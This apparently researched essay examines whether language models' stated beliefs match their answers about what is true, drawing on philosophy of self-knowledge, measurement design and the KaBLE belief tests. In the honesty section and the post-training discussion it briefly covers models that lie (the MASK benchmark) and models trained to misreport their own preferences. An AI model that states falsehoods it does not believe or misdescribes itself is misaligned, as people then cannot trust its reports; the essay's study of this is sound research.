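# Whether a language model's stated beliefs match its answers about what is true

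## The two questions and what belief can mean for a language model

A large language model, the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A user can ask a model about a factual statement, such as that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, in two ways. "Is Burundi south of Rwanda?" is a world question, because it concerns the subject matter, here geography. "Do you believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda?" is a belief question, because it concerns the model's own attitude. A model can give different answers to the two questions, whereas a sincere person will normally give the same answer to both, since people usually settle whether they believe something by considering whether it is true (philosophers call this the transparency of belief).

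People care whether a model's stated beliefs match its answers about what is true because they want to know what the model takes to be true, and asking is the easiest way to find out. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine models that interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. Such a model might rely on race or gender while giving a respectable justification, and the employer would have no good way to tell. Researchers can test a person's beliefs by offering a bet and seeing which side the person takes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot collect the winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money.

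Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier warned against belief questions in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They argue that a model asked about its beliefs only has to produce a reasonable answer of the kind its training favours, and that it probably does not introspect and decode a record of its own information. One alternative is world-directed elicitation, which infers what a model believes from its answers to world questions. But training shapes those answers too, so the case for world questions depends on how a model produces answers in general.

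### From probabilities to an answer

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of computing steps, called layers, transforms these lists and carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability after "New Orleans is in", and "banana" a low one. A token probability is the probability the model gives to a particular next token, such as "Yes" after a question.

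Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, in a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often.

Chance alone can therefore make the two answers differ. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 after both questions. Two independent draws match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so about a third of the pairs disagree even though the probabilities are the same for both questions. To guard against this, researchers can repeat each question and record the sample agreement, the share of repeated answers that are the same (many papers call it self-consistency). They can also read the token probabilities directly instead of sampling.

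Chance also affects the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case five separate times and asked several times for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the reported probabilities. The same model may therefore be in different states when it answers two questions in separate conversations. In a blog post, Wilder asks whether the holder of a belief would be the base model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with an entire conversation behind it.

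Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn token probabilities into a measure of how strongly a model believes a proposition p. They put a world question, "Is it the case that p?", and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and of all the ways of dissenting. The strength of belief, or credence, is then

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

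If assent gets 0.60, dissent gets 0.15 and evasions get the remaining 0.25, the credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Hofweber and colleagues don't count phrases like "I am quite sure that p" as assent, because these also comment on the model's own state, and they want to leave open whether that comment matches the credence. They concede that the formula captures only the belief that a model's answers reveal, and that it fails for a model that can lie.

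### How post-training teaches a model to describe itself

After pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, it does not yet answer like an assistant. Developers train it to do so in post-training, which also shapes how it describes itself. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and the developers adjust the model towards the highly rated answers. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) illustrates the effect with an invented politician, Boris Frump. Before this adjustment, a model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult. If the raters favour neutrality, the adjusted model will write something like "a well-known politician".

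The same process supplies the model's account of itself. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a view on which pre-training teaches a model many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", with its own goals, beliefs and values. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) shows how directly a developer can write such a character. Its training data consisted of 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-conceptions, and each dialogue contained only a question about the model's identity and a fitting answer.

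Post-training can also teach a model to deny things about itself. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, argues that models deny having preferences or experiences because developers trained them to. It also argues that a model trained to deny preferences it demonstrably shows has learned to report on itself unreliably. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) agrees that models learn these denials, but objects that such studies do not trace where in training the denials arise.

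None of this work is about geography, but it suggests one way for the two answers to diverge. A model may answer "Yes" to the world question but respond to the belief question with a learned formula ("As an AI, I do not have beliefs") because that question contains the word "you". The mismatch would come from how the model was trained to describe itself and would not indicate any doubt about Burundi.

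### Calibration and probes

Researchers also study the confidence behind an answer, whether they read it from token probabilities or ask the model to write it out as a number. Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency: of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Take a model that answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 of them right, a gap of 10 percentage points. It gives the other 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

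0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence helps tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an error of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Calibration also compares confidence with the facts, so it doesn't measure whether the model would give the same answer to a belief question.

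Some researchers instead examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. The probe receives only the numbers, not the text.

### A working sense of belief

Claiming that any of these methods measures belief requires some idea of what a belief would be in a model. For comparing answers, it is enough to define a belief as a state that carries information about whether X is true and guides what the model says and does. Both conditions matter. Hofweber and colleagues observe that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but nobody thinks the snow knows anything. The definition implies nothing about consciousness. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses a similarly minimal definition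 based only on behaviour. It requires that a model presents a statement as true, can give grounds for it and reasons from it, and it leaves open whether the model really believes anything.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more because they want to find beliefs inside the model. They set four standards for counting an internal representation as belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

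- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right on settled matters where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. String theory is no use for this test, since nobody has the answer key.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and survive rewording. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should fare the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
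- **Uniformity.** The same internal pattern should mark truth across subjects, for instance for the locations of cities as well as for the relative size of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose that it is raining, and a model advises taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the advice changes to the newspaper, they have evidence of use.

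No single standard is enough. A probe that scores well on accuracy may have found "true and easy to verify online" instead of "true", because the two coincide on any list of well-settled facts. Coherence has the same weakness, because a probe that detects "most Westerners believe it" can also give coherent results. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject, which would just make its beliefs harder for researchers to read.

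### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some philosophers think the search is misconceived. Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob, and then a simple chatbot, which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". Bob can look at a map, ask someone who knows, argue the point and change his mind. The bare language model contains only information about which words tend to follow which. On this view, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not amount to knowing where Burundi is. Wikipedia also contains the fact, but saying that Wikipedia "knows" it would be a figure of speech.

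Shanahan concludes that the simple chatbot built around such a model also has no beliefs, strictly speaking, but allows that talk of belief becomes more natural for a larger system that can check its words against the world and correct them. Many current assistants search the web, which brings them closer to that condition than the chatbot in the example. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the reductionist reading of the earlier paper and says the project is about the use and misuse of words.

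Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a more sweeping case in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens. They add that a model can contradict itself from one occasion to the next because it samples its words, whereas a person giving directions may choose among many wordings that all describe the same route.

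Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument from prediction rests on a confusion between a system's goal and its means of reaching it. An investor who cares only about profit still forms beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. They say that whether it does is "largely an empirical matter", and grant that in some circumstances nothing favours forming accurate beliefs, or any beliefs.

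Hofweber and colleagues raise a difficulty that this reply does not remove. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining oneself as the head chef of a French restaurant is not defective just because one isn't. The internal states of a purely pre-trained model serve only to predict the training text, and a false picture of the world that predicted the text well would serve that purpose perfectly. So these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, which makes truth a standard for the states as well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that suitably post-trained models "might well have beliefs", though they note that human raters can reward only what they believe is true.

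Smolin and Wilder propose an empirical test for belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts per case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the other answers. For the most capable models, this number ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were much worse for weaker models.

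This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of strong models in such tasks. It answers part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about contradiction, since the strong models' answers are consistent across different prompts. It does not settle the philosophical dispute, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They compared probability judgments with decisions, so their results do not show how a model would answer "Do you believe X?".

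Perfect consistency would be too strict a requirement for saying that a model has beliefs. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue, an audience member objects to the word "beliefs", and the speaker answers that people's reported beliefs also change with how they are asked. This is a fair defence of using the word, but it gives no reason to trust any particular report.

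### Agreement, accuracy and honesty

Three properties of a model's answers are easy to confuse. Agreement means the answers to the world question and the belief question match, whether or not either is correct. Accuracy means an answer is right about the world. Honesty means the model says what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying in language models, is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. The table shows how the three properties can vary for the true statement that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

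| What the model believes | Answer to the world question | Answer to the belief question | Agreement | Accuracy of the world answer | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi is south | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Honest |
| Burundi is not south | No | No | Yes | Wrong | Honest |
| Burundi is south | No | No | Yes | Wrong | Dishonest |
| Burundi is south | Yes | No, I have no beliefs | No | Right | Unclear |

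The model that is honestly mistaken and the model that lies give identical answers, so we cannot distinguish them by checking whether their answers to the two questions agree. In the last row, the model's answer about its belief is wrong under the working definition of belief. Whether that answer is also dishonest depends on what the model believes about itself, and the model may have learned in post-training that it has no beliefs to report.

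Even scoring agreement takes some care, because "no" can mean different things in the two answers. Someone with no opinion on whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars can truthfully say "No" when asked if they believe it does, and "I don't know" when asked if it does. A researcher who accepts only yes or no will force a mismatch on a sincere speaker. Scoring accuracy also requires an answer key, and scoring honesty requires a measure of the model's beliefs that does not simply repeat the answer being tested.

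## Why a sincere speaker's two answers should match

### Evans and the third world war

The idea that a belief question and a world question call for the same answer owes much to a remark by the philosopher Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Suppose someone asks you, "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" You think about armies, alliances and disputed borders rather than search your mind for a belief about war. You would do the same if the question were "Will there be a third world war?" Evans concluded that people can find out whether they believe something by using whatever procedure they have for finding out whether it is true.

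Evans wrote that you *must* answer this way, which is too strong. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020) point out in *Eyes Directed Outward* that you could truthfully say you have never thought about the matter and have no view. Gertler (2011) notes in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* that you might remember telling a friend this morning that you feared a war, and report the belief from memory. Most philosophers accept the weaker thesis that people can generally report their beliefs correctly by considering the subject matter.

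Conlan and colleagues also suggest a more mundane reason for the match. In ordinary conversation, people often hear "Do you think there will be a war?" as a question about the war rather than about their own mind, because the war is what the person asking wants to know about. Language models learn from text full of such exchanges, so a model may treat "Do you think X?" as a polite form of "Is X true?". Its two answers would then agree even if it couldn't report on itself.

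### Byrne's rule and Moran's commitment

The philosopher Alex Byrne turned Evans's remark into a rule:

If p, believe that you believe that p.

To follow it, you first work out whether p is true. If you conclude that it is, you form the belief that you believe p. For example, you look out of the window, see rain, and conclude "I believe that it is raining".

Reasoning from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining" can hardly go wrong, even though rain is not evidence about anybody's mind, because you cannot reason from "it is raining" without believing it. In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), Byrne calls such reasoning "strongly self-verifying", which means that the conclusion is true even if the premise is false. If the water on your window comes from a neighbour's hose, you are wrong about the rain but right that you believe it is raining. Someone who expects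 to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller promised it has no good reason for the belief, but still knows that they hold it.

The rule works only for your own beliefs. A similar rule for knowledge, "If p, believe that you know that p", fails whenever you are mistaken about p. The rule also fails for other people's beliefs, because the rain outside your window is a poor guide to what your friend André believes about the weather.

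Conlan and colleagues doubt that the rule gives people knowledge of their beliefs, because a person who bases a conclusion on an irrelevant reason seems irrational even if the conclusion is reliably true. This dispute matters little for comparing answers, since it is about whether the self-report counts as knowledge, not whether it is likely to be true.

Roche discusses a harder case from Christopher Peacocke in *Knowing What One Believes*. A university administrator sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, and she has excellent reasons for thinking so, but her hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it. She would answer "yes" if asked whether the degrees are equally good, and "yes" if asked whether she believes they are, but neither answer reveals the attitude that guides her choices. Some philosophers reply that she gains the belief while she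 considers the question and loses it afterwards. Roche leans towards Peacocke's reading, but on either reading, the agreement between her two answers doesn't predict how she will act.

Richard Moran explains the match differently in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He distinguishes questions that people answer by finding something out from those they answer by making up their minds. Edward Mark illustrates the difference with two dinners in *Looking Without to See Within* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. In a restaurant, you settle what you will eat by choosing from the menu, whereas at a dinner party you have to find out what the host is cooking. Moran thinks "Do I believe X?" is normally like the restaurant case, because you answer it by deciding what to think about X. He writes that "my awareness of my belief is awareness of my commitment to its truth". A person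 who affirms X but won't admit to believing it is refusing to stand behind their own statement.

Byrne objects that people have usually made up their minds already. Someone who believes that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii recalls the fact without weighing the evidence again. Mark adds that it is hard to explain on Moran's account how these self-reports amount to knowledge, but agrees that looking outward reveals beliefs as commitments rather than dispositions to act. The administrator fits this description well.

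Byrne's account requires only that a language model move reliably from "X" to "I believe X", while Moran's also requires that the model be committed to what it says. That commitment is much harder to establish.

### When the question creates the belief

Gertler's main objection is that considering a question may create a belief instead of revealing one. Suppose someone asks, "Do you believe that it is raining?" You have no idea, so you look out of the window, see rain and say yes. Your answer is true when you give it, but it would have been false when you were asked. Gertler compares this to answering "Are your toes wiggling?" by wiggling them.

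An obvious repair is to rule out new evidence. Most people have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but they can use what they already know to say at once that there are none. Gertler accepts that such an answer usually reveals a belief the person already had, at least implicitly. But she thinks the repair conflicts with Evans's idea, because a person who has to ignore the window and consult only stored information is looking inward.

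Stored information can mislead too. In another of Gertler's examples, Lucy has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When someone asks about their future on a day when she is worried about money, she thinks of Schroeder's poor prospects and answers that she doubts they will ever marry. The reasons that come to mind most easily need not be the ones that support her long-standing belief. Gertler bases this example on work by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, who found that people asked to explain their feelings often change those feelings to fit the explanation.

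Byrne replies that the rule was never meant to show what a person believed before examining the evidence. Roche defends it more fully, arguing that a person's judgement tends to match the belief they held at the start if they use no new information and make no new use of what they already have. Roche imagines a man who believes that Hillary Clinton will be the next president. News of her arrest would change his judgement. So would putting together three things he already believes: that Joe Biden will run, that Obama will endorse Biden if he runs, and that whoever Obama endorses will win. Without new information or new reasoning, asking him whether Clinton will be president should simply trigger the belief he already has.

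A language model can easily break both conditions. A web search supplies new information, and written reasoning can combine stored information in new ways. Smolin and Wilder found that the beliefs they inferred from models' answers changed meaningfully as the models reasoned. If a model reasons at length before one answer and gives the other immediately, the two may differ because its beliefs changed during the reasoning. Researchers who want to know what the model believed beforehand should switch off search and either prevent reasoning or keep it short for both questions. They can then hope to find a disposition to answer in a certain way, much like most people's belief about bicycles on the moon.

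### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Yet both halves could be true, since it can rain without your believing it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents you as believing it. The first half therefore presents you as believing that it is raining, and the second half denies that you do.

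A mismatch looks odd because a model that answers "Yes" to "Is it raining?" and "No" to "Do you believe that it is raining?" produces the two halves of Moore's sentence in separate conversations. But a mismatch isn't always a sign of insincerity. Gertler describes Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows this is a superstition, but when he spills salt he still feels a sense of doom and throws a pinch over his shoulder. Nick might reasonably say, "Spilling salt does not bring bad luck, but I believe that it does." The first half reports his considered judgement, and the second reports a habit of mind that persists despite it. Gertler thinks such statements are fairly common in therapy.

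In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, published the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They used 12 models: eleven from the openly available Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model answered both with and without written reasoning. The test used 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and turned each into three sentences supposedly spoken by someone called Robin:

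- a Moorean sentence: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- a coherent sentence: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- a contradiction: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

Zheng and colleagues then asked the models whether Robin's statement made sense, averaging the results over five wordings of the question. Except for Haiku with reasoning, the models accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often. People rank the sentences in the same order. Reasoning made every family accept the Moorean sentence less often, but by very different amounts. With reasoning, Qwen and Haiku rejected it, while K2 and Gemma still accepted it about half the time.

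Zheng and colleagues tested whether the models had only memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are odd. They reworded the second half of the sentences and also tried inserting other material between the halves. No model family accepted the altered sentences more often than the original, although a few individual models did.

They then put the same words in a different situation. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet contains "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Her remark is sensible because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without it.

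The classroom setting might have made models more lenient towards any sentence, so the experiment included two controls. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half is not on the worksheet, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it.

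Zheng and colleagues also tested how the models reach these judgements. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in and had each model rate how likely she was to say various sentences in each. They also gave the model a sentence and had it rate how likely each situation was. If a model judges sentences by thinking about speakers, the two sets of ratings should be consistent, but for most models they weren't. In one situation, Robin has checked that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe that it is false. Most models rated her as unlikely to say the Moorean sentence there, but when given the sentence, they rated that situation as likely. Such mismatches became more common with reasoning.

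The models' written reasoning suggests that they instead apply a remembered rule about a famous example. When the Moorean sentence came without context, in 70% of the reasoning traces the models cited Moore's paradox, or the principle that asserting something implies believing it, and then rejected the sentence. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces an answer.

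All these judgements are about Robin. Nobody asked the models whether *they* believed that the gate was closed. A model could recognise that Robin's sentence is absurd and still answer in one conversation that the gate is closed and in another that it has no beliefs about gates.

### Measuring agreement with paired questions

Testing a model's own answers requires a different experiment, in which a researcher asks the model both "Is X true?" and "Do you believe X?" about each statement in a list. The two questions should be as alike as possible apart from the mention of belief.

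The two questions should also be asked in separate conversations. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how models' answers influence their next ones, shows that a model that has just written "Yes" may repeat it to stay consistent. The study also balances the wording by asking for "Yes or No" in half of its instructions and "No or Yes" in the other half, then averaging the results. The list of statements should include both true and false ones, since a model that says "yes" to everything would otherwise appear to agree with itself perfectly.

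A researcher should let the model answer "I don't know" or decline, and should also read some longer answers. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) tested nine models and found that their forced yes-or-no answers did not match what they wrote freely, so the researchers read the responses by hand.

Finally, the researcher repeats each question in a new conversation to measure chance variation. Suppose that a model says "yes" to the world question with probability p and to the belief question with probability q, and otherwise says "no". Two answers to the world question match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two answers to the belief question with probability q² + (1 − q)². One answer to each matches with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this from the average of the other two leaves a simple result:

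average repeat agreement − agreement between the two questions = (p − q)²

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, repeats of the same question agree 82% and 52% of the time, an average of 67%. Answers to the two different questions agree 58% of the time. The difference is 9 percentage points, which equals (p − q)², or 0.3². If the wording makes no difference, p equals q and the difference is zero, even if the model's answers vary a lot between repeats.

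Here is an invented example with 100 statements.

| Answer to the world question | Believes it: yes | Believes it: no | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| False | 2 | 30 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 47 | 35 | 18 | 100 |

The answers match for 45 + 30 = 75 of the 100 statements, so agreement is 75%. Leaving out the 18 declined answers raises it to 75 out of 82, or 91.5%. The first figure measures how often the model gives a matching answer overall, and the second measures how often it matches when it takes a position. A paper that reported only one of them could make the same model look unreliable or nearly perfect, depending on the figure.

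Some of the matches would occur even if the two answers had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Among the 82 answered pairs, the model says "true" 50 times and "yes" 47 times, and it says "false" 32 times and "no" 35 times. Expected agreement is therefore

(50/82 × 47/82) + (32/82 × 35/82) ≈ 0.516

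and kappa is

(0.915 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.82

This is high, but it doesn't account for how much a model's answers vary between conversations. If repeating the same question for these 82 statements gave matching answers 93% of the time on average, chance variation would account for about 7 of the 8.5 percentage points of disagreement, leaving 1.5 for the difference in wording.

### Why the answers might differ

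Of the 25 mismatches in the example, 18 are declined answers and 7 are contradictions. The two kinds probably have different causes, which a researcher can look for separately.

- The model may read "believe" as a hedge. People say "I believe the shop is open" when they aren't sure, so the word can suggest weak confidence. It can also suggest faith. Models are sensitive to such verbs when users describe their own beliefs, as *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found. If the mismatch disappears when "think" replaces "believe", the verb is the likely cause.
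- Post-training may have taught the model to describe itself as having no beliefs. It should then decline at a similar rate whatever the statement is about. In the example, it declines for 17% of the statements it calls true and 20% of those it calls false, which fits this explanation.
- The model may be under pressure to give a particular answer, for instance because the user has already expressed a view or the topic is sensitive. Removing the user's view, or comparing sensitive statements with dull ones, would expose this.
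- Chance may have produced the difference. Repeating the questions shows how much disagreement to expect from this alone.
- The model may have no settled belief. Its answers to *both* questions should then shift when the researcher rewords them or gives the model irrelevant information.

These causes can also combine. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' answers to different decision prompts sometimes looked incompatible but fitted a single degree of belief, to which the models seemed to apply different cut-offs. Similarly, a model that is 70% confident in X might call X true because its confidence exceeds 50%, but say it doesn't believe X because it uses "believe" only for confidence of 80% or more. In that case, the mismatches should cluster among statements of middling confidence.

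### The nearest published experiments

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked models this matched pair of questions about their own beliefs and reported how often the answers agree. The closest is *Reliability Check* (Khatun and Brown, 2023), which gave 1,268 statements to text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, and compared its answers to several prompts. One was a plain question about the world, "Is this true?" Another opened with "As a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge" and then asked, "do you think the following statement is true?" The model had to answer yes or no at a temperature of zero, which removes most random variation.

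The model's answer changed for 127 statements, or 10%. Some of these changes have nothing to do with belief, because almost any change in wording can change an answer. Khatun and Brown also tried "Is this true in the real world?", which doesn't mention the model's opinion, and that changed 81 answers, or 6.4%.

| Type of statement | Changed by "in the real world" | Changed by "As a rational being … do you think" |
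|---|---|---|
| Facts | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Stereotypes | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| Controversies | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Misconceptions | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| Fiction | 19.3% | 23.9% |

Asking what the model thinks changed fewer answers about plain facts than adding "in the real world" did. The differences in the other categories are hard to interpret because the longer prompt also includes an instruction to be scientific. The model often responded that there was no scientific evidence for a statement, even when it had given such evidence in response to another prompt.

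The model also made fewer errors with the longer prompt. It got 60 of the roughly 650 statements with a known answer wrong, compared with 95 when asked "Is this true?" This doesn't support the idea that a plain question about the world always elicits more of what a model knows, though the longer prompt's appeal to science may explain the improvement.

Another problem with forced answers is that they can contradict what the model writes freely. Khatun and Brown found that, for "The Earth is the only known planet to support life", the model chose "No" with over 99% probability when limited to one word, but answered "Yes, this is true." when it could write freely. Some of the 127 changes may therefore come from the answer format rather than from a difference between what the model thinks and what it takes to be true.

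*TruthEval* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) includes a follow-up with Mistral-7B, a small open model, that dropped the reference to science. The new prompt opened with "As someone who prefers well-reasoned arguments" and again asked, "do you think the given statement is true?" The model hedged more often on this prompt than on the others. When asked simply whether it was true that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone in killing President Kennedy, it answered "No, this is not true." When asked what it thought, it replied that this was difficult to say with certainty. Either "do you think" or the mention of well-reasoned arguments may have prompted the hedging. The paper doesn't report how often the answers to the two prompts agreed.

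## How models handle the word "believe" when a user says it

The best evidence on how models understand the word "believe" comes from tests about the *user's* beliefs, because nobody appears to have asked models matched questions about their own beliefs.

### The KaBLE test

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of knowledge and belief. It uses 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true statements supported by reputable sources such as Britannica and NASA. The other half are versions of those statements with a key detail changed to make them false. Each sentence appears in 13 tasks, which gives 13,000 questions.

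Two of the tasks begin with the same words:

- "I believe that p. Is it true that p?"
- "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?"

After a user says "I believe that p", a model can be asked whether p is true or whether the user believes p. The right answer to the first question depends on p. The right answer to the second is always yes, because the user has just said so. In other tasks, the second question is about someone called James or Mary.

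When a user says "I believe that p", a model can be asked whether p is true and whether the user believes p. If p is true, the right answer to both questions is yes, so a model that mistakes the second question for the first will still answer correctly. Only false statements show whether a model can tell the two questions apart.

### The results for 24 models

The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published results for 24 models in November 2025. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, confirmed that the user held a stated belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

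Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives averages for newer models (GPT-4o and later) and older ones.

| | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Reduction when the user's belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
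| Reduction when a third person's belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The newer models were much better at spotting false statements and at accepting that a third person, such as James or Mary, might believe one, but hardly better at accepting that the user did. Dolan reports that they confirmed 95% of third persons' false beliefs but only 62.6% of the user's.

The newer models nearly always answer the question about James correctly, which counts against two explanations for their mistakes about the user's beliefs. The first is that people don't normally ask whether they believe what they have just said they believe, so a helpful listener might assume that the user wants to know whether the belief is correct. The question about James is just as trivial, so it should invite the same assumption. The second is that the models confuse "believe" with "know". Nobody can know something false, so "no"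 would be the right answer to "Do I know that p?" if p is false. The models probably don't have this confusion, because it should lead them to make the same mistake about James.

The defence works better for another KaBLE task, "Do I *really* believe that p?" On false beliefs, adding "really" reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan sees this as a possible sign of superficial pattern matching. But people often ask this question when they have doubts, so "no" isn't clearly a mistake.

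### Checking the fact instead of the belief

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, the KaBLE study's senior author, describes a user who tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, calls the error a "premature fact check" in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. In his view, a model should correct false beliefs, but only after acknowledging them.

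Quang Minh Nguyen and Luis Frentzen Salim argue in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* that models can identify the user's belief but answer the wrong question. They gave ten open models the KaBLE question in 18 versions, each with a different expression of belief, such as "I suppose that p. Do I suppose that p?" The right answer was still always yes. The table shows average accuracy for four of the expressions. The gap is accuracy on true statements minus accuracy on false ones, in percentage points.

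| Expression | True statements | False statements | Gap | False statements, if told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | 83.2% | 33.4% | +49.8 | 62.0% |
| I believe | 89.2% | 61.7% | +27.5 | 92.8% |
| I am 80% confident | 79.0% | 57.0% | +22.0 | 81.5% |
| I seriously doubt | 54.4% | 69.1% | −14.7 | 80.6% |

The reversed gap for "I seriously doubt" is good evidence for their explanation. If a model judges whether the user's attitude is *correct* instead of whether the user has it, it will wrongly answer "no" when the user says they believe a false statement, because that belief is mistaken. Doubting is a mistake when the statement is true, so with "doubt" the model will make its errors on true statements instead.

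The gap for "I vaguely remember" may be so large partly because people can't, strictly speaking, remember something that never happened. The user's stated confidence also affects accuracy. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate when users said they were between 0% and 80% confident. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model.

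Nguyen and Salim also had another model classify 9,000 samples of the models' written reasoning. In 42.9% of them, the models checked whether the statement was true. For example, one user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, reasoned that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and concluded that the answer was no. On false statements, the models were right 25.1% of the time when they checked the facts and 75.8% of the time when they didn't. They treated the belief as too personal to determine in only 2.1% of the samples, so that explains few of the errors.

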